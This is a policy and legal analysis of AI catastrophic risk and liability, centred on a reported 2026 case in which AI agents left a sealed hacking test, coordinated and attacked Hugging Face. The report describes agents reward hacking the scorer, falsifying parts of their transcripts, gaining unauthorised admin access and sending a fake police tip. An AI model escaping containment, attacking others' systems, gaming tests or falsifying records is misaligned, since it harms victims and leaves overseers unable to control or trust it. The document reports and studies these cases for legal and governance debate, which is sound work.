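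The experts held developers of general-purpose models most responsible for addressing nearly all the risks, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. Both groups usually scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility, even for malicious use. This suggests that the experts would expect a well-meaning developer to guard against other people's malice. A high score doesn't imply that a developer wants the harm, because the study's measure of responsibility combined obligation, ability and causal influence.

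The probabilities are uncertain and may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did. The panel also disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and for risks such as misalignment there is no historical frequency to check the estimates against.

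An older survey, reported in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), asked 396 US registered voters and 118 machine-learning researchers in October 2023 to rate 18 scenarios for the next decade or two. Voters were generally more worried than the researchers, and the gap was especially large for misuse, such as terrorist attacks with AI-designed biological weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues couldn't tell whether the voters were overreacting to an emotive subject or the researchers were complacent.

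The survey is a poor comparison of malice and accident because its scenarios differed in more than intent. The accident scenarios were the failure of a safety system, such as one for detecting disease, and a loss of society's ability to tell what is true. An accidental leak of an AI-designed virus would have been a fairer match for the terrorist's weapon, but the survey did not include one.

### Why past shares are a poor guide to catastrophe

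Most incidents in the databases are small and frequent, but a rare disaster could account for most of the expected harm. Suppose there are 1,000 AI incidents a year, each doing $1 million of damage, and half are deliberate. Deliberate and accidental incidents then each do a total of $0.5 billion of damage a year. Now add a 0.5% chance per year of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which adds $5 billion to the expected annual harm. Malice accounts for 92% of the total if only a malicious developer could cause the catastrophe, and 8% if only an accident could. In both cases there is a 95% chance that ten years will pass without the catastrophe, and the incident records from those years will look the same.

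Ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 26% a year, one decade in twenty would pass without one. AI systems are also changing so quickly that the risk in 2016 is a poor guide to the risk in 2026. A count of casualties would also miss failed attempts such as Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks, which apparently harmed nobody.

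People who classify AI incidents also have to infer intent afterwards, mostly from press reports, and journalists can rarely see the internal documents that would show whether a company ignored a warning. The "unintentional" category therefore includes reckless developers, negligent ones and those who did everything right, although the law treats all three differently. It would probably also include a malicious developer who disguised an attack as an accident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a classifier could have defended labelling the incident either intentional or unintentional, because the agents were pursuing a goal but no human seems to have wanted the break-in.

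The risk may have no single correct split between carelessness and malice, because some catastrophes need both. Suppose 40% of the risk comes from accidents, 20% from malicious developers who work alone, and 40% from attackers who steal a careless lab's model. Eliminating carelessness would remove 80% of the risk, and eliminating malice would remove 60%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either change would prevent the thefts.

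The amount of harm each rule would prevent matters more to a lawmaker than who causes the larger share. Suppose careless developers caused 90% of the expected harm and malice caused the other 10%. A safety rule that prevented 5% of the harm from carelessness would reduce the total by 4.5%, while police work that prevented half of the harm from malice would reduce it by 5%. So even strong evidence that most of the risk came from carelessness wouldn't by itself justify dropping separate measures against malice.

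## The 2026 rogue-agent cases and the problem of proving intent

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things that would have been crimes if a person had done them, although nobody at the companies running them had asked them to. The best documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the models and was running the agents itself, so there was no outside user to share the blame.

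### What happened at Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw the agent had to exploit was useless to an attacker.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11 and ended two days later, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

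The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

If the agents were people, their recorded reasoning would be strong evidence against them. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack quickly joined it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents joined because they expected it to help the group's cheating research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

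OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21. According to CFO Dive, the company credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack, and said the main lesson was that security and safety must keep up with the models' growing abilities. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26, the same day as the outside investigators' 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

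The outside investigation is much better evidence about the agents than about the company. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out how well the company's safeguards worked, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators spent only six days on site and delegated much of the reading to AI tools that they call "often-unreliable". They admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their wording, though they stand by their conclusions.

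A court would want to know what OpenAI's staff knew before July 8. Wijk and colleagues mention two possible warning signs. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and on June 26 a model gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. But their report doesn't establish whether anyone at the company had noticed either by the time the test began.

### Why the US hacking law fits badly

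The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US criminal law against hacking. Its offences for damaging computers already vary the penalty with the offender's state of mind:

| What the offender did | State of mind about the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly sent code or commands that damaged a computer | Intended it | 10 years |
| Intentionally entered a computer without authorisation | Was reckless about it | 5 years |
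| Intentionally entered a computer without authorisation | None required | 1 year |

(The two longer terms require certain kinds of harm, such as losses of at least $5,000.)

An intruder can therefore be guilty without wanting or expecting any damage. But each offence requires that someone deliberately sent the harmful code or entered the computer. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No human at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, or even suggested it.

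Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to the current CFAA for a charge. He also doubts that an amendment would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology. His doubt about an amendment seems easier to answer, because Congress could make it an offence to run any software in reckless disregard of the risk that it will break into other people's computers. That rule would cover a simple worm as well as an AI agent.

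Courts have dealt with a self-directed program before. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread much faster than he had expected and crashed computers across the early internet. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

Morris's worm selected its own targets, so a program's independence doesn't protect the person who releases it from liability. But Morris wanted his worm to get into other people's computers, while OpenAI started its agents in an environment they weren't supposed to leave. The CFAA would easily have covered a criminal gang that told the same agents to break into Hugging Face.

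The CFAA also lets victims sue hackers for their losses, but it excludes claims for negligent software design. Hugging Face would therefore have trouble using it against a company that was merely careless. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

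### When surprise turns into knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the CFAA might still apply. He told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know they were able to. By the second, third or fourth incident, he argues, a company at least knows what its agents are capable of.

Similar incidents have happened repeatedly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. OpenAI's agents later turned out to have attacked other targets too. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

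However, knowing that agents sometimes hack isn't the same as knowing that a particular agent is about to. Suppose that each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack on an outside system, and that a lab runs 5,000 such tests a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one attack during the year is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

Criminal courts normally consider what a defendant knew about the particular act. The lab's managers can be practically certain that an attack will happen this year, which seems to fit the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge, but before any single test they should expect no attack. Similarly, a construction company may be almost sure that someone will die on one of its many sites over the next decade, but prosecutors don't charge it with knowingly killing the worker who dies.

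Kajunju's argument is therefore stronger as a case for recklessness. A lab that has read about the Hugging Face attack and runs a similar test behind a similar barrier could easily count as reckless. But the CFAA has an offence of recklessly causing damage and none of recklessly gaining access.

A company might come closer to knowledge once an attack is under way. If an engineer sees signs that an agent is inside someone else's system and decides not to look further, a court could treat this as wilful blindness. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it, which reflects poorly on its safety work but would help it argue in court that it did not know.

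Prosecutors would also have to decide whose knowledge counts. One team may have seen the warning signs while another launched the test. In a 1987 case about a bank's failure to report large cash transactions, a US appeals court allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to go further and find that a company had criminal intent when no single employee did.

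### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired the September hearing. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

Press reports differ about what prosecutors would have to prove. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a plan to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The most detailed account is in Chinese, by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. It gives these standards:

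- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking.

The second version is probably closer to the bill, because Roll Call was reporting on Hawley's plans before the senators announced the legislation. Stanciuc, writing after the announcement, also describes liability for developers that fail to set reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. If the second version is right, the standard for developers is essentially negligence, since "should have known" covers a lab that never thought about the danger.

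Under that standard, OpenAI couldn't plausibly deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack, because it was testing how well they hacked. A case about the July attack would depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. A lab couldn't protect itself by refusing to test, because a court could still find that it should have known about the risk.

The operator's standard is stranger because, as 葉 describes it, the operator must have knowledge, while the recklessness seems to belong to the agent. An operator that suspected its agent might attack someone, and ran it anyway, could escape liability, while a developer could be guilty of a crime for a danger it had overlooked. This would be hard to defend if the operator was better placed than the developer to stop the attack. However, this criticism relies on a translated summary, which is a weak basis for judging the bill's exact wording.

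The bill would impose civil and criminal liability under these standards, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Negligence is an unusual basis for prison, and courts could easily misjudge negligence here because nobody has much experience deciding how well a lab should contain an agent that is trying to escape. Congress could keep the negligence standard for damages and fines but require recklessness for prison.

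The senators announced the bill on October 1, according to Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service. Graham describes it as introduced, but LaCasse reported a day later that the senators planned to introduce it. Either way, it faces the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act. Its prospects look poor for now, because Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. Other Republicans at the hearing mostly stressed competition with China.

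### Lawsuits in place of new rules

The Trump administration prefers to rely on lawsuits. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Lawsuits work only if victims can win them, and Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed punitive damages for near misses, warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

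Weil's "could" matters because victims of a careless lab may still have a negligence claim. The gap is widest when the lab took reasonable care by current standards and the agent attacked anyway. According to Stanciuc, Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would close this gap by making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The Hawley-Murphy bill would not hold a developer with reasonable safeguards liable.

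California is already testing how far existing law can go. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident by August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on November 16.

The suit is civil and relies on two state laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and doesn't require proof that the company meant any harm. A public nuisance is something that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous, even though they hadn't meant to poison anyone.

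The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that the company removed protections from its models during experiments, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, broke its internal policies, and made misleading public assurances about safe testing.

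The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If staff saw the signs and carried on, the company was probably reckless. If they overlooked them, it was at most negligent. That difference could decide the verdict in a criminal trial for recklessness, but in a civil case California can plead both and leave the question of OpenAI's mental state until the evidence is in.

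California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those the state calls risky, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Those remedies may matter more than the penalties. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of the 80 or so times OpenAI lost control of its agents, the maximum would be about $200,000. It could be much higher if the court counted each person who relied on a misleading statement.

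OpenAI has replied publicly that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. It also points to stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. The first point is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but as a defence it may hurt the industry, because it supports Kajunju's argument that the major labs can't claim to be surprised by a problem they have all identified.

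### Crimes without a guilty mind

Lawmakers could respond to the difficulty of proving intent by no longer requiring it. Ohm told the senators that criminal law has a role, but that hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident leads to death or serious physical injury. That would cover an attack that shut down a hospital's emergency department, one of Hawley's examples, but not the attack on Hugging Face, which isn't known to have physically hurt anyone.

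Krook goes further in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* and proposes strict liability offences for public or systemic harm. Such offences would avoid two difficulties raised by the July attack. The agents acted without instructions, so there was no human order to find. The company's contribution was largely a failure to contain and monitor its agents, and courts are reluctant to punish omissions.

The drawback is that a conviction would no longer distinguish a reckless lab from a careful one, which matters for deterrence as well as fairness. Suppose a lab can spend $50 million on containment that cuts the chance of an attack during a test from 2% to 0.5%. If an attack leads to a $1 billion fine regardless of care, the containment saves the lab only $15 million in expected fines. If the fine applies only to labs without proper containment, it saves the full $20 million. Under either rule, the fine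 would have to be larger to make the containment worth its cost to the lab.

The fine would have to exceed $3.3 billion under strict liability and $2.5 billion under the fault rule. So a fault rule can induce the same care with a smaller fine, provided that the court can recognise proper containment. If it can't, strict liability works better. Adding Canada's defence of reasonable care to Krook's offences might combine some advantages of both rules.

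### Treating the agent's intent as the company's

Another approach is to look for intent in the agent and attribute it to the company. Ohm suggested taking any of the long reports on the July incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

This shows how serious the conduct was, but the obvious defendants in such an indictment would be the employees. To convict OpenAI, prosecutors would also have to attribute the employees' crime to the company. Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Courts have applied this rule even when the company had forbidden the conduct.

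Under an attribution rule for AI, a court might first decide whether the agent's conduct counted as intentional, perhaps using factors like those Gervais and Nay propose in *The Phantom Agent*. It would then ask whether the agent was doing the company's work and acting for the company's benefit. The July agents were working on a task OpenAI had given them. Whether they were acting for OpenAI's benefit is doubtful, since a company that wants to know what its models can do gains nothing from a faked score.

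Evidence about an agent's intent can be unusually direct because many models, unlike people, write out their reasoning as they work. But it can also be unreliable. In small tests, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. The agents were apparently trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators, but a falsified record is a problem for a court either way.

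Future models may also reason in ways that people can't follow. According to 葉, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the hearing that this could happen within 12 months. He asked Congress to require readable logs of models' reasoning. Without such a requirement, a company liable for its agents' recorded intentions would have a reason to stop recording them.

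A more basic objection is that attribution puts careless and even careful developers in the same category as malicious ones. A lab that took every reasonable precaution could still be legally treated as a deliberate hacker because one of its agents had formed a plan. The Model Penal Code avoids this for most crimes because it allows a company to be convicted only if its board or a senior manager authorised the crime, took part in it or recklessly tolerated it. Under that test, an AI developer's liability would depend on the conduct of its board and senior managers. For example, senior managers who kept running agents after repeated break-ins might well have recklessly tolerated the next one.

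Ayres and Balkin prefer objective standards, such as reasonable care, which do not depend on the agent's state of mind. These standards seem better for damages, where little depends on whether the agent's conduct is called intentional. Criminal penalties are easier to justify if based on the recklessness of identifiable managers than if based on an intention that no human had.

The table compares how these approaches might apply to the July attack.

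| Approach | Whose state of mind matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA as it stands | A person who knew the access was unauthorised | Prosecution probably fails |
| Hawley-Murphy bill, as 葉 describes it | The developer, who knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Depends on whether the safeguards were reasonable |
| Trahan's draft bill | Nobody's | Hugging Face could probably recover its losses |
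| Ohm's strict liability proposal | Nobody's | No liability without serious physical injury |
| Krook's strict liability offences | Nobody's | Depends on whether the harm was public or systemic |
| Attributed intent | The agents' | Depends on whether they acted for OpenAI's benefit |

### Finding out whose agent acted

All these approaches require someone to trace the agents to a company. Hugging Face managed this in July, and OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. A less cooperative operator might have denied it. Some of the agents worked through a cloud computer that another company's customer had rented, so anyone who followed the traffic only that far would have suspected the wrong party.

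A House bill from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler is meant to make AI agents easier to trace. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for identifying agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Gottheimer wants companies to be able to identify the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them".

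Malicious operators would have little reason to identify themselves, but labels could still help. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a company's website and ten of them have malicious operators. If 98% of the ordinary agents carry a valid label and only one of the ten malicious ones does, about 209 agents will be unlabelled, nine of them malicious. The company could block all 209 and lose only 2% of the ordinary agents, but it couldn't assume that any given unlabelled agent was malicious, since about 96% of them wouldn't be.

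A label might not survive a loss of control. Agents that falsify their own transcripts might also remove or forge a label, so the developer would have to attach it somewhere the agent couldn't reach. Even then, an agent that took over someone else's computer could appear under that person's name.

Even a correct label identifies only the operator, and the same attack could come from a lab that lost control of its agents or a criminal who ordered it. As rogue incidents become more common, the criminal can more believably claim that the agent acted by itself. The most useful evidence against that claim would be the operator's instructions and its response after learning of the attack. An honest lab would normally stop its agents and warn the victim. CFO Dive reports that one bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to preserve the records that investigators need. Without such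 a requirement, a criminal operator may hold the only copy of the instructions and have a strong reason to delete it.

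## How AI safety laws and bills treat the developer's intent

The main AI safety laws apply to developers based on the size of the model or the company, whatever the developer intends to do with the model. The developer's state of mind usually matters later, when an authority judges a false statement or sets a fine. The table lists the four main statutes and two US proposals.

| Law or proposal | Whom it covers | Main demands | Where state of mind matters |
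|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a general model, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | Exception for honest and reasonable statements |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Same thresholds | Similar framework, names of major owners, incident reports within 72 hours | Same exception |
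| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Same thresholds | Similar to New York, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | Same exception |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or that the European Commission designates | Testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports | Fines require intent or negligence |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Companies that earn at least $500 million from systems developed with over $100 million of computing | Ability to shut systems down, obedience to emergency orders | Some emergency powers depend on conduct that a developer or operator did not intend, and culpability affects fines |
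| Anthropic's draft bill | Leading AI labs | Outside evaluation, with a judge able to block a release | Nowhere, in press accounts |

### What counts as a catastrophe

The three states share a definition of catastrophic risk. It appears in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

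- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition covers both deliberate misuse and loss of control. California's legislators wrote that they were concerned about "both malicious uses and malfunctions". New York's matching passage omits those words, but its definition is the same. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that Illinois kept the other states' exclusions, such as help that relies on publicly available information and lawful federal government activity.

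The definition covers cyberattacks only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who let a model attack a power grid on its own would create a catastrophic risk under this definition, but one who directed every step of the same attack might not. This restriction would make sense in a law about runaway agents, but it is odd here because the law gives malicious use as a reason for acting.

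Article 55 of the EU AI Act deals with "systemic risk", which includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security that can spread on a large scale. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths for this harm. A Code of Practice gives the details. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers that follow the Code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

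*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Code's weapons category as covering "attacks or accidents", and its cyber category as covering any large-scale, sophisticated attack that a model makes possible, whether or not a person supervises it. The Code therefore seems to avoid the gap in the state laws, though its chairs and vice-chairs describe it as a voluntary way to comply with the Act.

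### How the statutes treat state of mind

New York and Illinois copy California's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including its exception for statements that are both honest and reasonable. A false statement made honestly but carelessly therefore still breaks all three laws. It carries the same maximum fine as a deliberate lie, although a court might treat the lie as a more severe violation.

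The *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of New York's law that banned only "knowingly" false or misleading statements, which would have spared developers who made them carelessly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state later cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The engrossed Illinois bill, the version that passed its first chamber, sets the same maximum fines as New York's final law.

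These fines are small for the companies that could face them. A developer counts as "large" only if it has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even a $3 million fine would be less than 0.6% of its yearly revenue. The laws may still work through publicity, or because big companies generally prefer to obey the law.

The fines also apply only to large developers. A group that trained a model above the computing threshold but sold nothing would still have to publish a basic report on any model it released and report serious incidents. But the penalty clauses would not apply to it if it ignored these duties. California could perhaps use its unfair competition law, but that law covers unlawful business practices, and a doomsday cult might not be running a business.

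The EU's fines are much larger, reaching 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission has been able to impose them since August 2, 2026, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026). For a company with €50 billion in turnover, 3% is €1.5 billion. Article 101 of the Act allows such a fine when a provider breaks the rules "intentionally or negligently". A careful provider that broke a rule by bad luck should avoid a fine, while careless and malicious providers face the same maximum fine.

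The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) may help the Commission decide what counts as negligent. It generally requires developers to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless simpler ones can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. A developer that signed the Code and then relied on outdated tests would have trouble arguing that it had been careful.

### Whether a malicious developer would be big enough

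A rich malicious group could cross the computing thresholds. Suppose an AI chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for nearly five months. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million. Aum Shinrikyo, with more than $1 billion in assets, could have afforded it. Reaching the EU's lower threshold would cost about $14 million.

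Most malicious developers would have no reason to train a large model from scratch. SB 53 applies to a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power. This is the only intention that matters for coverage, and it concerns the size of the training run. Someone who downloaded a huge model and spent $200 removing its safeguards would not have used that much computing power, so they would probably fall outside the law even though their model was just as capable as the original.

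The three state laws might also fail to cover a specialised weapon, because they apply only to models that developers train on broad data and design for general use. A model built only to design pathogens would not meet that description, however much computing power it used.

The thresholds will also miss a growing number of dangerous models as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. California's legislators anticipated this, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state might then need further laws. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

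Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* notes that the European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk because of its particular characteristics, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Both decisions depend on what the model can do, so a provider can't avoid the rules by proving that it has good intentions.

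The EU AI Act has a different limit. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, it regulates only models on the EU market and excludes research and prototypes before that stage. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act might therefore apply to a terrorist group in Europe that used such a model for an attack without selling it, though the group would be unlikely to notify the Commission.

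### Regulating the company instead of the model

Revenue is a poor test for a project that has no customers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest using spending instead. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The government would then regulate the developer's activities as a whole. The duties could range from publishing safety information to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants.

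Ball and Ramakrishnan object to model-based rules partly because training compute is an unreliable guide to a model's ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model whose answers improve when it uses more computing power to produce them. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Training compute is also hard to measure. Regulators would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to make artificial training data.

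A rule that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would avoid some of these problems, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. Rules about models alone also would not cover dangers that come from the company. For example, a developer might hire a saboteur without checking their background, or let a hostile state steal a secret algorithm.

A company could try to evade a spending rule by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that the splitting would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. That seems right for well-known labs, but a secret project would not report its spending.

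They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, where many bad actors could use them, and admit they have no very good answer to it. Strict controls on who may possess or use such models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would instead invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using the best AI models for defence.

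Regulation by developer is a single-category approach because it sorts companies by spending, so it treats a well-meaning lab the same as a malicious one. It would cover a well-funded project with no revenue, which can't be fined under the state laws. But its $1 billion threshold is about seven times the estimated cost of crossing California's computing threshold, so it would miss some projects that California covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the amount adjustable and discuss laws that use both kinds of test. Covering developers that meet either test would leave fewer gaps.

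### Shutdown orders and blocked releases

Several competing bills would create a federal framework, but Congress has not agreed on one. Some deal mainly with liability. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) mentions two others, the FRONTIER AI Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most relevant to intent, because some of its powers apply only to conduct that a developer or operator did not intend.

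The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system after any of these incidents:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage, from conduct that a developer or operator did not intend
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
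- pursuit by the system of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

If a malicious developer ran its own system and it killed a thousand people as planned, the deaths would not by themselves justify an order. The bill seems to work better when a criminal misuses someone else's system, because the developer didn't intend the deaths, even though the operator did. That reading depends on the phrase "a developer or operator", which a court could also interpret more narrowly.

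The bill also exempts anyone who uses a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes, which would include a cult that built an AI weapon for its own use. The Secretary could change the bill's size thresholds by regulation, but apparently not this exemption. The bill covers only companies that offer their systems to others through an online service or similar means.

For companies it does cover, the bill considers state of mind more directly than the state laws do. In setting a fine, the Secretary would have to consider how culpable the company was, whether it tried in good faith to comply, and whether it reported its own violation. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A reckless company whose system brought in $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, might prefer to pay. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney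 General to seek a court order, which would be harder to ignore.

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that safeguards should be mandatory. But the bill's definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time. The Secretary could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents left their environment. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence about systems that escape.

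Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes senators' talks in September about a broader duty, which would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This "duty of care" would be an objective standard, so good intentions would not satisfy it. Intent could still matter if a developer fabricated the proof, because knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Officials could demand proof only from developers they knew existed.

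Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would involve a judge. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system that escaped human control. These limits resemble the states' definition.

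Under the procedure described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each lab and its models. An evaluator who found a danger that met the proposal's threshold would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department, which would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington. TechSpot mocks the threshold for seeming to accept 49 deaths, which is a little unfair because other laws would still apply to smaller disasters. But Congress could reasonably choose a lower number, since blocking a release is a mild remedy for a company that has done nothing wrong.

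The draft's focus on release is a bigger weakness. The Hugging Face attack happened during OpenAI's own testing, and a malicious developer might never release its model. The draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. That would protect labs from arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic has reason to want this protection. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to Anthropic's new models.

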